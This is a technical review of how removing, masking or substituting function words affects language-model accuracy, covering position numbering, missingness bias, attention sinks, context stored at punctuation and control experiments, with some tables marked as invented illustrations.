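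Hase and colleagues reach this conclusion by argument, not by an experiment that isolates the effect of the seed on such measurements. If they are right, models trained with different seeds should disagree more on ablated input than on intact input, which anyone with several seeds can check. Yang and colleagues found that masking results were unstable across runs, which is consistent with this prediction, though three seeds are too few to draw a firm conclusion.

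Unfamiliar input can also make a drop look too small. In another experiment, Hase and colleagues searched for the few words that best preserved a classifier's confidence in its original answer. They kept 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the tokens and measured

$$\text{Sufficiency} = f(x)_{\hat{y}} - f(x_{\text{kept}})_{\hat{y}}$$

where $f(x)_{\hat{y}}$ is the probability of the original answer given the whole text, and $f(x_{\text{kept}})_{\hat{y}}$ is its probability given only the kept tokens. They averaged the result over the four levels. One of the tasks was SNLI, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

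With the best search, ordinary BERT models were on average 1.65 points more confident on SNLI after losing most of the text than before. An SNLI text has about 24 tokens, so the strictest level leaves two, which is rarely enough to tell whether one sentence follows from another. Models that had also trained on incomplete texts lost 14.16 points of confidence with the same search, which is more believable.

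The search picks the most favourable of many candidates, so its results do not show what happens when words are removed at random. They do show that a model can stay confident on a fragment without good reason, so a small drop in confidence after an ablation is poor evidence that the missing words were unnecessary.

### Five ways to remove the same words

If several removal methods take away the same words, any difference in accuracy between them must come from something other than which words were removed. Hase and colleagues used this idea to compare five methods. They trained ten BERT models and ten models of RoBERTa, a BERT variant, on SNLI, and the same number on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews that a model labels positive or negative. They then removed a random 20, 50 or 80% of the tokens, using the same tokens for every method.

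| Method | What happens to a removed token | Accuracy on ablated text |
|---|---|---|
| Attention masking | other tokens cannot attend to it | one of the two best |
| Placeholder | the placeholder from BERT's original training replaces it | one of the two best |
| Deletion | the remaining tokens close up | up to 4.72 points below attention masking |
| Zero vector | zeros replace its token vector | up to 10.45 points below the placeholder |
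| Averaging | a second model suggests replacements, and the classifier's predictions are averaged over them | often more than 10 points below the best method |

The largest reported gap between deletion and attention masking was for RoBERTa on SST-2. The masking in that experiment rescales the remaining attention weights to add up to one and keeps the original position numbers. Given the equivalence between masking and deletion described earlier, the gap must come from the position numbers, as long as the special first token, which such classifiers normally use to make their prediction, stays unmasked. This makes the comparison easier to interpret than the one with GPT-2 models, where details of the scoring and the mask are unclear.

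Leaving gaps in the position numbers, as masking does, did less harm than renumbering the remaining words, as deletion does. Either deletion misled the classifiers by making separated words appear adjacent, or the original numbers helped them by preserving the true distances between words.

Hase and colleagues also trained BERT models on both whole and incomplete SNLI texts, using every method except averaging. Accuracy on ablated text improved by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between methods almost disappeared. The only significant difference they report is 2.23 points, between attention masking and zero vectors with 80% of tokens removed. If the original numbers had provided much useful information, masking should have kept an advantage over deletion. The false neighbours are therefore the likelier explanation, at least for this task.

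The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because these models were BERT on SNLI, where the better methods already differed little. The better of masking and the placeholder beat the third-best method there by at most 1.61 points. Nobody repeated the training with RoBERTa on SST-2, where deletion had done much worse. Random gaps also reveal little about a sentence's structure, whereas gaps left by function words often mark the edges of phrases.

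According to their appendix, Hase and colleagues obtained all the accuracies by making ten versions of each text with different random tokens missing and counting the majority answer as the model's prediction. Even with 80% of tokens removed, the chance that a given token is missing from all ten versions is only $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%, so the ten versions together contain nearly 90% of the text. Accuracy on a single version would probably be lower than these results suggest.

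The averaging method was so slow that it was run on only one version of each text, so it did not benefit from voting. Some of its deficit of more than 10 points may come from the missing vote, so its poor result is not good evidence that plausible replacements confuse a model more than deletion does.

These experiments removed random tokens, including content words, from the input to classifiers that judge meaning. Their figures can't be applied to function-word ablations in grammar tests, because those ablations always remove the same kinds of word and keep nearly all the content, and a grammar test may depend on a single word. The experiments do show that the way of removing words can change accuracy by several points even when the choice of words stays the same.

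### Usable information in distant text

O'Connor and Andreas applied retraining to language models that predict the next word. Their measure, usable information, is the amount by which some context can improve the predictions of a particular kind of model:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = \min_{\theta \in \mathcal{V}} L_\theta(Y) - \min_{\theta \in \mathcal{V}} L_\theta(Y \mid X)$$

Here $Y$ is the word to predict, $X$ is the context, and $\mathcal{V}$ is a family of models, such as transformers of a given size. $L$ is the prediction loss, so each term is the lowest loss any model in the family can reach, without the context or with it. In practice, researchers train a model for each case and use its loss as an estimate.

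Usable information counts only what models of the chosen kind can use. Classical information theory instead assumes a reader of unlimited ability, so an encrypted book contains as much information as the original, even though it is useless to a reader who can't decrypt it.

To measure an ablation, one can compare three trained models. All of them see the nearby text whole. One sees nothing else, another also sees the whole distant text, and the last sees the distant text after the ablation. The share of usable information that the ablation removes is

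$$\text{share removed} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{whole}}}{L_{\text{nearby}} - L_{\text{whole}}}$$

A share of 0 means the ablation did not make the model's predictions worse, and a share of 1 means the ablated text was no better than having no distant text.

On English Wikipedia, even drastic ablations removed little. Deleting every word except the nouns took away less than 15% of the usable information, and so did shuffling the words within each sentence. Keeping all the content words and dropping only the function words cost almost nothing. At the longest distances the share was even slightly negative. (In theory that can't happen to the best possible model, which could ignore whatever doesn't help, but a trained model is only an estimate of the best one.)

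As mentioned at the start, the same kind of stripping did substantial harm when it happened only at test time. Invented losses show what the contrast can reveal:

| Distant text at test time | Distant text in training | Loss | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 3.00 | 100% |
| whole | whole | 2.90 | 0% |
| content words only | content words only | 2.91 | 10% |
| content words only | whole | 3.04 | 140% |

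In the last row, the model does worse than one that has no distant text. Removing all the information in the distant text would raise the loss only to 3.00, so any increase beyond that must come from how the model handles input it was not trained for. For the increase up to 3.00 (the first 100%), this result does not separate the effect of lost information from the effect of unfamiliar input.

Deleting words at test time does not always do harm. *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* tested an older kind of network, which reads words one after another and has no position numbers. Although the network had trained on complete text, dropping function words more than 20 tokens back made no real difference. Content words mattered more, and dropping them from five tokens before the target and further back raised perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the predictions are, by about 65%. Deletion cannot give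 such a network misleading position numbers, which may be one reason why losing distant function words did no real harm. No experiment has isolated this effect, and the two studies differ in many other ways.

For studies of grammar, O'Connor and Andreas's result is mainly a warning about method. The nouns and verbs in distant paragraphs indicate the topic, which helps a model predict later words even without information about how those sentences were structured. Function words could add almost nothing to prediction from hundreds of tokens away and still be essential from three tokens away, a distance the experiments did not test.

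### Missingness bias

Unfamiliar input can also push a model's errors in one direction. Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias, a systematic skew in a model's outputs that comes from the way features were removed. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure it by comparing how often a classifier chooses each answer before and after an ablation:

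$$\text{MissingnessBias} = D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_c q_c \log \frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of intact inputs for which the model chooses answer $c$, and $q_c$ is the corresponding share of ablated inputs. If the shares stay the same, the result is zero.

The formula can be adapted to minimal pairs. Imagine 1,000 pairs that differ in number, where the plural sentence is correct in half of them:

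| Correct sentence | Pairs | Right before ablation | Right after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| plural | 500 | 450 | 470 |
| singular | 500 | 450 | 120 |

The ablation reduces accuracy from 90% to 59%. Before it, the model chose the plural sentence half the time. Afterwards it chooses the plural in 850 pairs, correctly in 470 and incorrectly in 380. The formula, using natural logarithms, gives a bias of 0.27. The average drop of 31 points combines a slight improvement on the half of the test where the plural is correct with a much larger decline on the other half.

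The measure misses errors that balance out. If the model had got 295 pairs right in each half, accuracy would still be 59% but the bias would be zero. A skew can also be a sensible response to lost information. With no evidence left about number, a model trained on more plurals than singulars in such sentences does best by always choosing the plural. A high value is therefore clear evidence of a problem with the removal only when the missing parts were irrelevant to the answer.

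Jain and colleagues compared how two image classifiers respond to missing input: ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as tokens. They blacked out patches for ResNet, and for the transformer they dropped the corresponding tokens while keeping the positions of the others. When a random half of each image was removed, ResNet's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated categories, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". A photograph covered in black squares looks a bit like a crossword, so ResNet seems to have responded to the pattern of removal. The transformer's predictions stayed spread over the categories.

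ResNet also changed its answers quickly when the least relevant patches were removed first. Once a quarter of the image was missing, its new answers were mostly unrelated to the original ones, while the transformer's were still related to what the image showed.

This comparison changes both the model and the removal method. To separate their effects, a further test blacked out patches for the transformer too. The transformer still showed much less bias than ResNet, and dropping tokens instead reduced its bias further, so both the type of model and the removal method matter.

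Another of their experiments comes closer to removing a whole class of words. They removed the people from 21,634 photographs and checked whether the models still recognized the other objects. The transformer's answers about those objects changed less than ResNet's. Some change may be reasonable, since a person in a photograph makes certain objects more likely, just as "the" makes a noun more likely.

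Jain and colleagues also showed how the bias can make an ablation test useless. They ranked patches by importance in four ways, one of them random, and removed the top patches of each ranking. ResNet's predictions changed at about the same rate whichever ranking they used. The transformer's predictions changed most with the ranking made for that model and little with the random one. After ResNet was trained on images with half the patches missing, its results also differed between rankings. The same training made little difference to the transformer, and the team concluded that transformers do not need retraining when researchers drop tokens.

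That conclusion is encouraging for attention masking, which is equivalent to dropping tokens in this way. However, dropping tokens may do more damage to text than to photographs. Neighbouring patches of a photograph often show parts of the same object, so the remaining patches can make up for the missing ones, but one missing word can change who did what to whom in a sentence.

Transformers can show the bias even with images. Sridhar and colleagues describe a vision transformer trained to find brain tumours. Blacking out irrelevant parts of a scan changed its answer from "tumor" to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. On average, its answers also shifted towards "healthy" as more patches were removed.

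Sridhar and colleagues also ran one of the few recent tests on a large language model. BERT, RoBERTa and the earlier networks described so far date from 2019 or before and are much smaller than the systems of 2026. The study used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2024. The model answered multiple-choice medical questions with up to 90% of the words ablated, which the researchers did by replacing the words with a meaningless string, deleting them or masking attention to them. They also fine-tuned the model on incomplete questions.

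Even after fine-tuning, the bias was 0.17 on one set of questions and 0.15 on the other. If the model had at first chosen each of four answers equally often, a bias of 0.17 would mean that one of them had risen from 25% of its choices to about 52%. Image classifiers trained the same way had a bias of at most 0.027. Training on incomplete input therefore seems to have been less effective for text, but some of the remaining bias may be sensible guessing. When nine in ten words of a medical question are missing, the model often has no reason to prefer any answer and may choose the same letter each time.

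A simple linear correction of the outputs often reduced the bias more than fine-tuning did. Sridhar and colleagues take this as evidence that the bias is often superficial, meaning the model still extracts useful evidence from the remaining words but its final answers are skewed. If so, part of a drop in accuracy could come from this skew rather than from the loss of information the model needs. They acknowledge that the bias may be harder to correct in other kinds of model.

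None of this tests function words or grammar, and a 2024 model of this size is well behind current ones. A larger model may handle broken sentences better because it was trained on more headlines, notes and typing errors, but that is a guess. Outsiders would also find it hard to check this on the leading commercial models. They can delete words from a prompt, but blocking attention requires access to the model's internals, which the companies seldom give.

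## What else a function word's position does in larger models

In larger models, the position of a function word such as "the" may hold a summary of the preceding text. It may also be an attention sink, a token that receives much of the model's attention regardless of its meaning. In both cases, removing the word could lower accuracy even if the model never used it as a grammatical cue.

### Context stored at function words

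To find out how much earlier text the vectors at a single token contain, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, combined that token's vectors from all layers into one. They then trained a copy of the model to reconstruct everything before the token from this combined vector. Their score is

$$C_i = -\log P(w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1} \mid e_i)$$

where $e_i$ is the combined vector for token $i$ and $w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1}$ are the tokens before it. A low score means that the earlier text is easy to recover.

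On passages from Wikipedia, determiners, prepositions and punctuation marks had the lowest scores, while nouns and adjectives had the highest. Determiners and punctuation held the most context in every model tested, including several sizes of the OPT, Phi and Llama families.

One likely reason is that a left-to-right model predicts the next word from the current position. Thousands of nouns can follow "the", so at that position the model needs whatever context helps it choose among them. *Memory Retrieval and Consolidation in Large Language Models through Function Tokens* (Zhang, Lin and Li, 2025) similarly suggests that function words and punctuation activate the most predictive features of the context, and that models learn this because most of the training loss comes from predicting the content words that follow. If so, the context at "the" may only help predict the next word, and later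 words may never use it.

Recent models also store a lot of context at full stops. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, 2026) trained small decoders to rebuild a sentence from the vector at its final full stop. They tested seven models, including GPT-2 XL, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. The decoders rebuilt sentences like "The spy helped the poet" correctly every time, even from a first-layer vector. When sentence structure was more varied, they usually reproduced more than half of the sentences word for word.

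The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds because the simple sentences combined 80 nouns and 16 verbs, which allows only about 100,000 different sentences, and each vector had at least 1,600 numbers. McCoy and colleagues also acknowledge that, as with a probe, the decoder's success does not show that the model itself uses the information. The same applies to the scores for determiners.

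### Deletion in larger models

Razzhigaev and colleagues went on to delete function words and punctuation from two tests. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and BABILong hides the facts needed for an answer in up to 4,000 tokens of unrelated text. These are the results for two of their four models, in percent correct:

| Text | Llama 3 8B, MMLU | Llama 3 8B, BABILong | Mistral 7B, MMLU | Mistral 7B, BABILong |
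|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 43.0 | 38.8 | 42.3 | 37.3 |
| No stopwords | 36.5 | 33.1 | 35.9 | 32.4 |
| No punctuation | 41.9 | 35.9 | 41.1 | 32.2 |
| No stopwords or punctuation | 35.1 | 30.7 | 35.0 | 31.4 |
| No articles | 41.5 | 38.9 | 41.3 | 36.8 |
| Words chosen by GPT-4o | 40.3 | 36.0 | 39.2 | 31.2 |

Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so Llama 3 8B lost 6.5 of its 18 points above chance when stopwords were removed. Razzhigaev and colleagues conclude that models often store important context in these words, which would explain why removing them lowers accuracy.

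The results for articles fit this explanation poorly. Determiners had some of the lowest reconstruction scores, yet deleting "a", "an" and "the" lowered Llama 3 8B's score by only 1.5 points on MMLU and not at all on BABILong. Deleting articles should have a smaller effect than deleting all stopwords, but the lack of any drop on the test with the longest texts is surprising if the model keeps important context at articles. Stopwords also didn't matter consistently more in long texts. Deleting them lowered scores more on BABILong than on MMLU in two of the four models and less in the other two.

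Deleting stopwords can change a question's meaning, which is a simpler explanation for much of the damage. The paper gives only examples from its stopword list, so the list may include "not", as common lists do. Deleting that word from "Which of these is not a mammal?" reverses the question.

The GPT-4o condition should have avoided this, because Razzhigaev and colleagues told GPT-4o to delete stopwords and punctuation only where the meaning would survive. But they also told it to remove the least important ones if removing all of them would change the meaning, so some meaning could still be lost. On BABILong, Mistral 7B and the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, did slightly worse after this selective deletion than when every stopword and punctuation mark was removed. GPT-4o may have made unintended changes while copying out thousands of words. The differences may also be noise, since the paper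 gives no margins of error.

The study did not delete an equal number of other words for comparison, so it does not show that function words are special. It also did not test masking, which could have shown how much of the harm came from renumbering the remaining words. But masking a word in every layer removes both its identity and the context stored at its position, so it would not have isolated the effect of the stored context. After either deletion or masking, the remaining words can also gather the same context themselves, so a small drop in performance would not show that the intact model did not use the stored context.

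Tests on newer models leave these questions open. Chokshi (2026), in *Lexical Prompt Compression for Large Language Models*, deleted stopwords from 1,242 prompts to GPT-4o-mini but kept negations and question words. This shortened the prompts by 29.6%, and the answers scored 0.913 for similarity to the original answers, where 1 is a match. This score cannot replace accuracy, because an answer can be very similar to the original and still differ in the one word that makes it right.

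*Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) reports results for Qwen-3.5-4B, released the same year. On GSM-Symbolic, a set of mathematical word problems, suppressing high-attention prompt words lowered accuracy from 72.8% to 67.9%, while suppressing low-attention words lowered it only to 72.3%. On AQUA-RAT, another mathematics test, neither treatment lowered accuracy. The comparison provides little evidence about function words because it sorts words by attention rather than grammatical class. The work on sinks below also shows that attention is an unreliable guide to what a word contributes.

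### Erasing the vectors at punctuation marks

A more direct test of stored context lets the model build its vectors and then erases some of them partway through. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, did this with GPT-2 Small, a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion. They first fine-tuned the models to answer true, false or unknown to short logic problems such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" After fine-tuning, GPT-2 and Gemma got 96% right and DeepSeek 93%.

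At one layer at a time, the team replaced vectors with zeros in two ways:

- **Necessity:** they erased the vectors at full stops and question marks and kept all others. If accuracy collapsed, the model needed the punctuation at that layer.
- **Sufficiency:** they kept only the vectors at full stops and question marks. If accuracy stayed high, those vectors contained everything the model still needed.

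| Model | Layers where punctuation was sufficient | Layers where it was both necessary and sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | the last five | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek | the first and the last | 1 of 24 (the first) |
| Gemma | 12, 15 and 17 | none |

The GPT-2 result may simply reflect token position. In the last five layers, the question mark alone was necessary and sufficient, and in the example it is the last token of the prompt. A left-to-right classifier normally takes its answer from the last token. If this one did, the question mark would have to be necessary in the late layers, even if punctuation has no special role. The differences between models could then partly reflect where each model's prompt ended.

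Another result shows that erasing vectors does more than remove information. At layer 4 of GPT-2, accuracy was high when only the question mark's vector remained, but low when only the full stops' vectors were erased. Missing information cannot explain the low accuracy, since the model did better with the question mark's vector alone. When Chauhan and colleagues kept that vector and restored a growing share of the other words' vectors, accuracy gradually fell. They suggest that the extra vectors dilute the question mark's.

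They also ran an exchange test, which avoids setting vectors to zero. They replaced the vector at the first full stop in one prompt, such as the one after "Dave is nice", with the vector at the first full stop in another, such as the one after "Ben is purple". They then asked whether Ben was purple. In DeepSeek, answers matched the inserted sentence just over 20% of the time at most layers but about 60% of the time at layer 4. The effect in GPT-2 also peaked at layer 4, while the swap had little effect on Gemma. This is better evidence that the first two models use context stored at a full stop, because their answers followed the content of the inserted vector.

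The models differ in size, position encoding and training, so the study cannot show why Gemma behaved differently. Chauhan and colleagues suggest it may be because Gemma was trained partly to imitate a larger model, or because of how much text each model can process at once. They tested only full stops and question marks. If results for these vary so much between three models, a result for "the" or "that" in one model is weak evidence about another.

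### Attention sinks

A position can also matter without storing anything about the text. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts that researchers discovered attention sinks when they tried to save memory by discarding a model's oldest tokens. Prediction worked until the first few tokens were gone, and then perplexity rose by orders of magnitude. Keeping just four initial tokens restored performance, although those tokens had almost no meaning.

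The usual explanation is that the softmax makes attention weights add up to one, so a head's attention has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. A token with little effect on the output is a convenient place for it.

Which tokens play this part depends on the model. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that sinks coincide with a few enormous numbers in a token's vector, sometimes thousands of times larger than typical values. They sorted models by where these numbers occur:

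| Location | Examples |
|---|---|
| First token only | GPT-2, LLaMA2-13B |
| First token, and the first full stop or line break | LLaMA2-7B |
| First token, punctuation, and some words such as "and", "from" and "of" | Mistral-7B, LLaMA2-70B, Phi-2 |

In models of the last kind, some of the attention sinks are function words, so removing function words could disrupt attention throughout the text.

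The team set the enormous numbers in LLaMA2-7B to zero at the layer where they first appear, which changed at most four numbers. Average accuracy on five tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%, about what guessing would give. Replacing the numbers with their averages over many texts instead left accuracy at 68.94%. The model depended on the numbers being present, but they contained almost no information about the particular text.

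The same kind of replacement could help distinguish sinks from stored summaries. A summary differs from text to text, so replacing it with an average should make the model's predictions worse, whereas a sink should work about as well with the average. Sun, Chen and colleagues averaged only the enormous numbers, not whole vectors, so their result does not rule out useful information stored in the rest of the vector.

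Sinks can move, which makes the effect of removing one hard to predict. *House of Cards* (2024) found that in Mistral-7B the first full stop had the enormous numbers, but not when a beginning-of-text marker came before it. Deleting that full stop might therefore do more damage when the marker is absent. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that removing the marker itself can also seriously harm models that learned to rely on it.

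Some tokens become attention sinks only in a model's middle layers. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes such tokens in long mathematical solutions. In one 14-billion-parameter model, they became sinks at layer 22. These sinks could appear anywhere in the text, usually at tokens with little meaning. They occurred in several generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, but not in Llama 3.1 or Phi-4. The paper leaves open how they affect output quality.

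Newer designs may avoid the problem. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trained models with a gate that lets an attention head contribute nothing when there is nothing useful to attend to. Some versions of the gate eliminated sinks with almost no loss in prediction quality. Diffusion language models, which fill in many hidden words over several rounds, also have sinks, but *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that masking the strongest ones does little harm.

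For short grammar tests on GPT-2 models, the main concern is the first token. If it is a determiner, removing it makes the next word the attention sink. Deletion gives that word the first position number, but masking leaves it with a later one, which a GPT-2 model may handle less well. Keeping a marker visible at the start of the input in every condition would remove this difference.

### Replacing words and redirecting attention

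Replacing function words instead of removing them keeps the number of positions the same, but the replacement may have its own effects. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, replaced prepositions with line breaks and measured how far the probability of a later content word fell. In OPT-1.3B, replacing the prepositions among the preceding 50 tokens lowered the probability by 9.4 percentage points, compared with 6.3 for replacing the same number of content words. Over the preceding five tokens, replacing prepositions had the smaller effect, lowering it by 6.4 points compared with 12.6 for content words. In a Llama model of similar size, replacing prepositions did not lower the probability more than replacing content words at any of the 21 distances tested.

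Dangal and Shakya suggest that OPT uses function words to relay information from distant context, and that Llama needs them less because its attention scores already include the distance between words. That would fit the pattern, but the line break is a poor choice of neutral substitute. It is an attention sink in some models, and dozens of line breaks in a passage could disturb attention regardless of which words they replaced. Dangal and Shakya acknowledge that line breaks can have a structural role. They also found that the estimated drops varied by up to a factor of two between identical runs.

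They then tried the opposite intervention, adding a constant to the attention scores of function words and punctuation in every layer. At the strongest setting, this raised attention to those tokens by 16–24%. The change did not significantly help GPT-2 or the smaller Llama model, and in OPT small gains at short distances roughly cancelled small losses at long ones. They conclude that function words matter because of what the model computes at their positions, not because of how much attention they receive.

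The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because a trained model may already get as much as it needs from these positions. Extra attention would then not help, even if blocking attention did serious harm. They also checked the rise in attention only at a distance of five tokens, although most of the distances they tested were longer.

### Separating identity from stored context

A mask could in principle separate a function word's identity from the context stored at its position. As described earlier, blocking attention only from the word to earlier text removes that context but leaves the identity available to later words. Comparing this with the intact model and with a mask that hides the word completely gives two differences. Here they are with invented accuracies:

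| Condition | Word's identity | Context stored at its position | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | available | available | 80% |
| Attention from the word blocked | available | removed | 76% |
| Attention to the word blocked | removed | removed | 68% |

The first 4 points would measure stored context, and the other 8 would measure the word's identity. Yang and colleagues blocked attention in both directions, so their masking results combine the two effects.

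The split is imperfect because the model needs earlier text to work out a function word's grammatical role. In "brian thought that", the last word probably starts a clause, while in "brian bought that" it more likely refers to an object. If the model cannot use the verb when it processes "that", later words receive only information about the word itself, without its role. Some of the 4 points may therefore come from losing that role, which is part of the cue under study.

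The mask also disturbs the prediction of the next word, so a test is safer if the critical word comes later. At later words, the model may recover the missing context directly from "brian" and "thought", so the first difference could be small even if the model normally uses the summary.

Many newer models have a more serious problem. When "that" can attend only to itself in every layer, its vectors are exactly what they would be if it were the first token of a text. This is because each layer's attention step uses only the word's own vector, and Llama and Qwen models represent position only by the distance between tokens, which is zero here.

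The first token is normally an attention sink. Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed each vocabulary item at the start of a text in seven Llama and Qwen models, and more than 98% of the items developed the very large activations that accompany sinks. A mask that isolates every function word would therefore give nearly all of them these activations, and they would probably draw attention away from the content words.

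This mask would also hide much of the word's identity, which it was meant to preserve. These models rescale every vector before each attention step, and the enormous numbers then outweigh everything else in the vector. In LLaMA2-7B, different sinks become almost identical as early as the second layer, so "that" and "the" would be hard to tell apart from then on. Sun, Canziani and colleagues did not test this mask, but the consequence follows from their measurements and the attention formula. It may not apply to GPT-2, where an isolated word still has its own position vector.

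Letting each function word attend to a beginning marker as well as to itself should reduce the problem. The word is then no longer isolated, and the marker contains no information about the sentence because it comes before everything else. Researchers can check whether this works by measuring how much attention the function words receive before and after masking.

A researcher could also adapt the exchange test. In "brian thought that rebecca was criticizing him", they could replace the vectors at "that" in every layer with those from "anna thought that". This changes only the stored context, since the word and its position number stay the same. The new vectors come from an ordinary sentence, so nothing turns into a sink. If the model's preference for "him" over "himself" weakens, later words were probably using information about Brian stored at "that".

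## Controls that narrow the explanation

Exchanging vectors requires access to every layer of a model. Simpler controls change the position numbers, the choice of words, the training or the final scores. Each tests another possible explanation for a drop in performance, but most introduce a new problem.

### Position numbers

Masking keeps the old position numbers and ordinary deletion assigns new ones, so comparing the two changes the removal method and the numbering at once. Two more treatments separate these changes. A researcher can delete the function words but let every remaining word keep its original number, or mask the function words and renumber the remaining words as if they were adjacent. Neither requires any training, only a program that accepts position numbers as input. Here are invented accuracies for a model that scores 73% on intact sentences:

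| Function words | Original numbers | New consecutive numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 66% | 61% |
| Masked | 69% | 64% |

The usual comparison is between masking with the original position numbers (69%) and deletion with new ones (61%), a gap of 8 points. Changing only the numbers lowers the score by 5 points under either removal method. Changing only the removal method, from masking to deletion, lowers it by 3 points with either set of numbers. So 5 of the 8 points come from position numbers and 3 from something else.

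That 3-point difference should not exist, because a correct mask gives the same result as deletion when the numbering is the same. It may come from a leak in the mask, a prediction made from a masked word, or a word whose tokens changed after deletion. A researcher can check for each of these and fix it.

The 5 points have two possible causes, because the original position numbers both mark where function words stood and keep separated words apart. A researcher could distinguish them by moving the gaps. In the example, the original numbers are brian (1), thought (2), rebecca (4), criticizing (6) and him (7), and a version with misplaced gaps might be brian (1), thought (3), rebecca (4), criticizing (5) and him (7). If accuracy is higher with the true gaps, their location probably helps. But the misplaced gaps also separate "criticizing" from its object, which could itself lower accuracy,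 so the test needs many random placements.

Another control keeps every word in the sentence but leaves gaps in the position numbering. Any drop in performance then comes from the unusual numbering alone.

### Removing equally many other words

Removing many words may do damage whichever words they are. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, measured how much accuracy BERT classifiers lost on three tasks when one token was missing and when about half were:

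| Task | Tokens per text | Drop, one token deleted | Drop, about half deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 20 | 3.5 points | 16.4 points |
| Sentence pairs | 24 | 4.9 points | 25.7 points |
| Reading questions | 299 | 1.1 points | 17.9 points |

Deleting every function word from "a dog is happily chasing another dog in the garden" removes five of its ten words. To control for how much is removed, a fair comparison deletes or masks the same number of other words from the same sentences, chosen at random over several draws.

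In the same study, Pham and colleagues deleted the 10% of words that mattered most to a film-review classifier, then trained new classifiers on the shortened reviews. Accuracy fell from 92.6% to 74.6%. When they deleted a random 10% instead, it fell to 89.2%. So about 3 of the 18 points would have been lost by deleting that many words at random, and the other 15 depended on which words they deleted.

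Matched removal requires only extra runs of the model, but good matches are hard to find. In "brian thought that rebecca was criticizing him", "him" has to stay because it is the critical word. That leaves four words that could be deleted as a match for the two function words, "that" and "was". Deleting "rebecca" and "criticizing" produces "brian thought that was him", which no longer tests the same rule. The filters for function-word deletions have to apply to matched deletions too, and they may discard many of them.

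The words should also match in their distance from the critical word and in how well the context predicts them. BERT can estimate predictability by predicting each word from the text on both sides. Many content words as predictable as "of" belong to set phrases such as "hot air balloons", so a well-matched sample may not be typical of content words.

Even well-matched content words carry information of their own, so removing them can also hurt performance. If removing function words causes a larger drop, that is good evidence that the number of words removed doesn't fully explain the effect. A smaller drop is inconclusive, because the content words may have been more important.

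One way around this is to put an unrelated sentence before each test pair and remove function words only from that sentence. The input then contains the same kind of broken English, but the pair is intact. This probably understates the harm broken English does, though, because gaps close to the critical word are likely to disturb a model more than distant ones.

### Substituting other words

Substitution keeps the number of words the same, so it avoids false neighbours and gaps. Yang and colleagues already made suitable test sentences for their altered versions of English:

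| Replacement | Test sentence |
|---|---|
| None | brian thought that rebecca was criticizing him |
| Random function words | brian thought since rebecca until criticizing him |
| Function words set by the next word | brian thought albeit rebecca with criticizing him |
| Invented words | brian thought blat rebecca wam criticizing him |

They gave each version of the sentences to the models trained on that version. Giving every version to the models trained on natural English would be an easy substitution test, because the sentences and models already exist.

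If swapping "that" for "since" lowers a model's performance, the model is sensitive to which function word it is given. The size of the drop doesn't measure how much "that" helped, because the swap also adds a misleading cue. "Since" suggests a clause about time or cause, so a model that interprets it correctly may do worse than one that ignores it.

Replacing a word with another of the same class is less misleading. Changing "was" to "is" keeps the sentence grammatical, but it also keeps most of the cue, so a small drop would show only that the exact form doesn't matter much.

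Replacing a word with an invented one, such as "blat", avoids introducing a specific wrong meaning. But a tokenizer trained on natural English may split "blat" into several tokens, which still shifts the positions of the words after it. The model may also treat "blat" as a noun or a name, since new English words are usually content words.

### Why generated replacements fail on predictable words

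A language model can choose replacements that fit the context, which should keep the input natural. Pham and colleagues tested a method of this kind called Input Marginalization. It hides one word and uses BERT to list candidates for the gap. It then runs the classifier on each completed text and averages the results, weighted by BERT's probabilities. In its simplest form, the importance of word $i$ is

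$$a_i = f(x) - \sum_w p(w \mid x_{-i})\,f(x_{-i}, w)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the classifier's confidence in its answer for the original text, $x_{-i}$ is the text without word $i$, and $w$ is a candidate replacement.

The trouble is that the original word is one of the candidates. Let $q$ be the probability BERT gives it, and let $\bar{f}$ be the weighted average confidence over all the other candidates. The formula then becomes

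$$a_i = (1-q)\,(f(x) - \bar{f})$$

However much the classifier depends on the word, the score shrinks by the factor $1-q$. BERT's top candidate was the original word 49% of the time for film reviews, 59% for sentence pairs and 65% for reading questions. In those cases its average probability was between 0.81 and 0.86. At 0.81, the score cannot exceed 0.19, even if replacing the word would take the classifier's confidence from 1 to 0. (The published method compares log-odds instead of probabilities, but a word that BERT restores with near certainty still scores close to zero.)

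In one text about "hot air balloons", BERT gave "hot" a probability of 0.9997, so even if replacing it with other words lowered the classifier's confidence by 50 points, "hot" would score only 0.015 points. Pham and colleagues randomized the weights of the classifier's last layer three times, and the scores for "hot", "air" and "balloons" stayed near zero each time. The scores reflected how well BERT could guess the words and showed almost nothing about the classifier.

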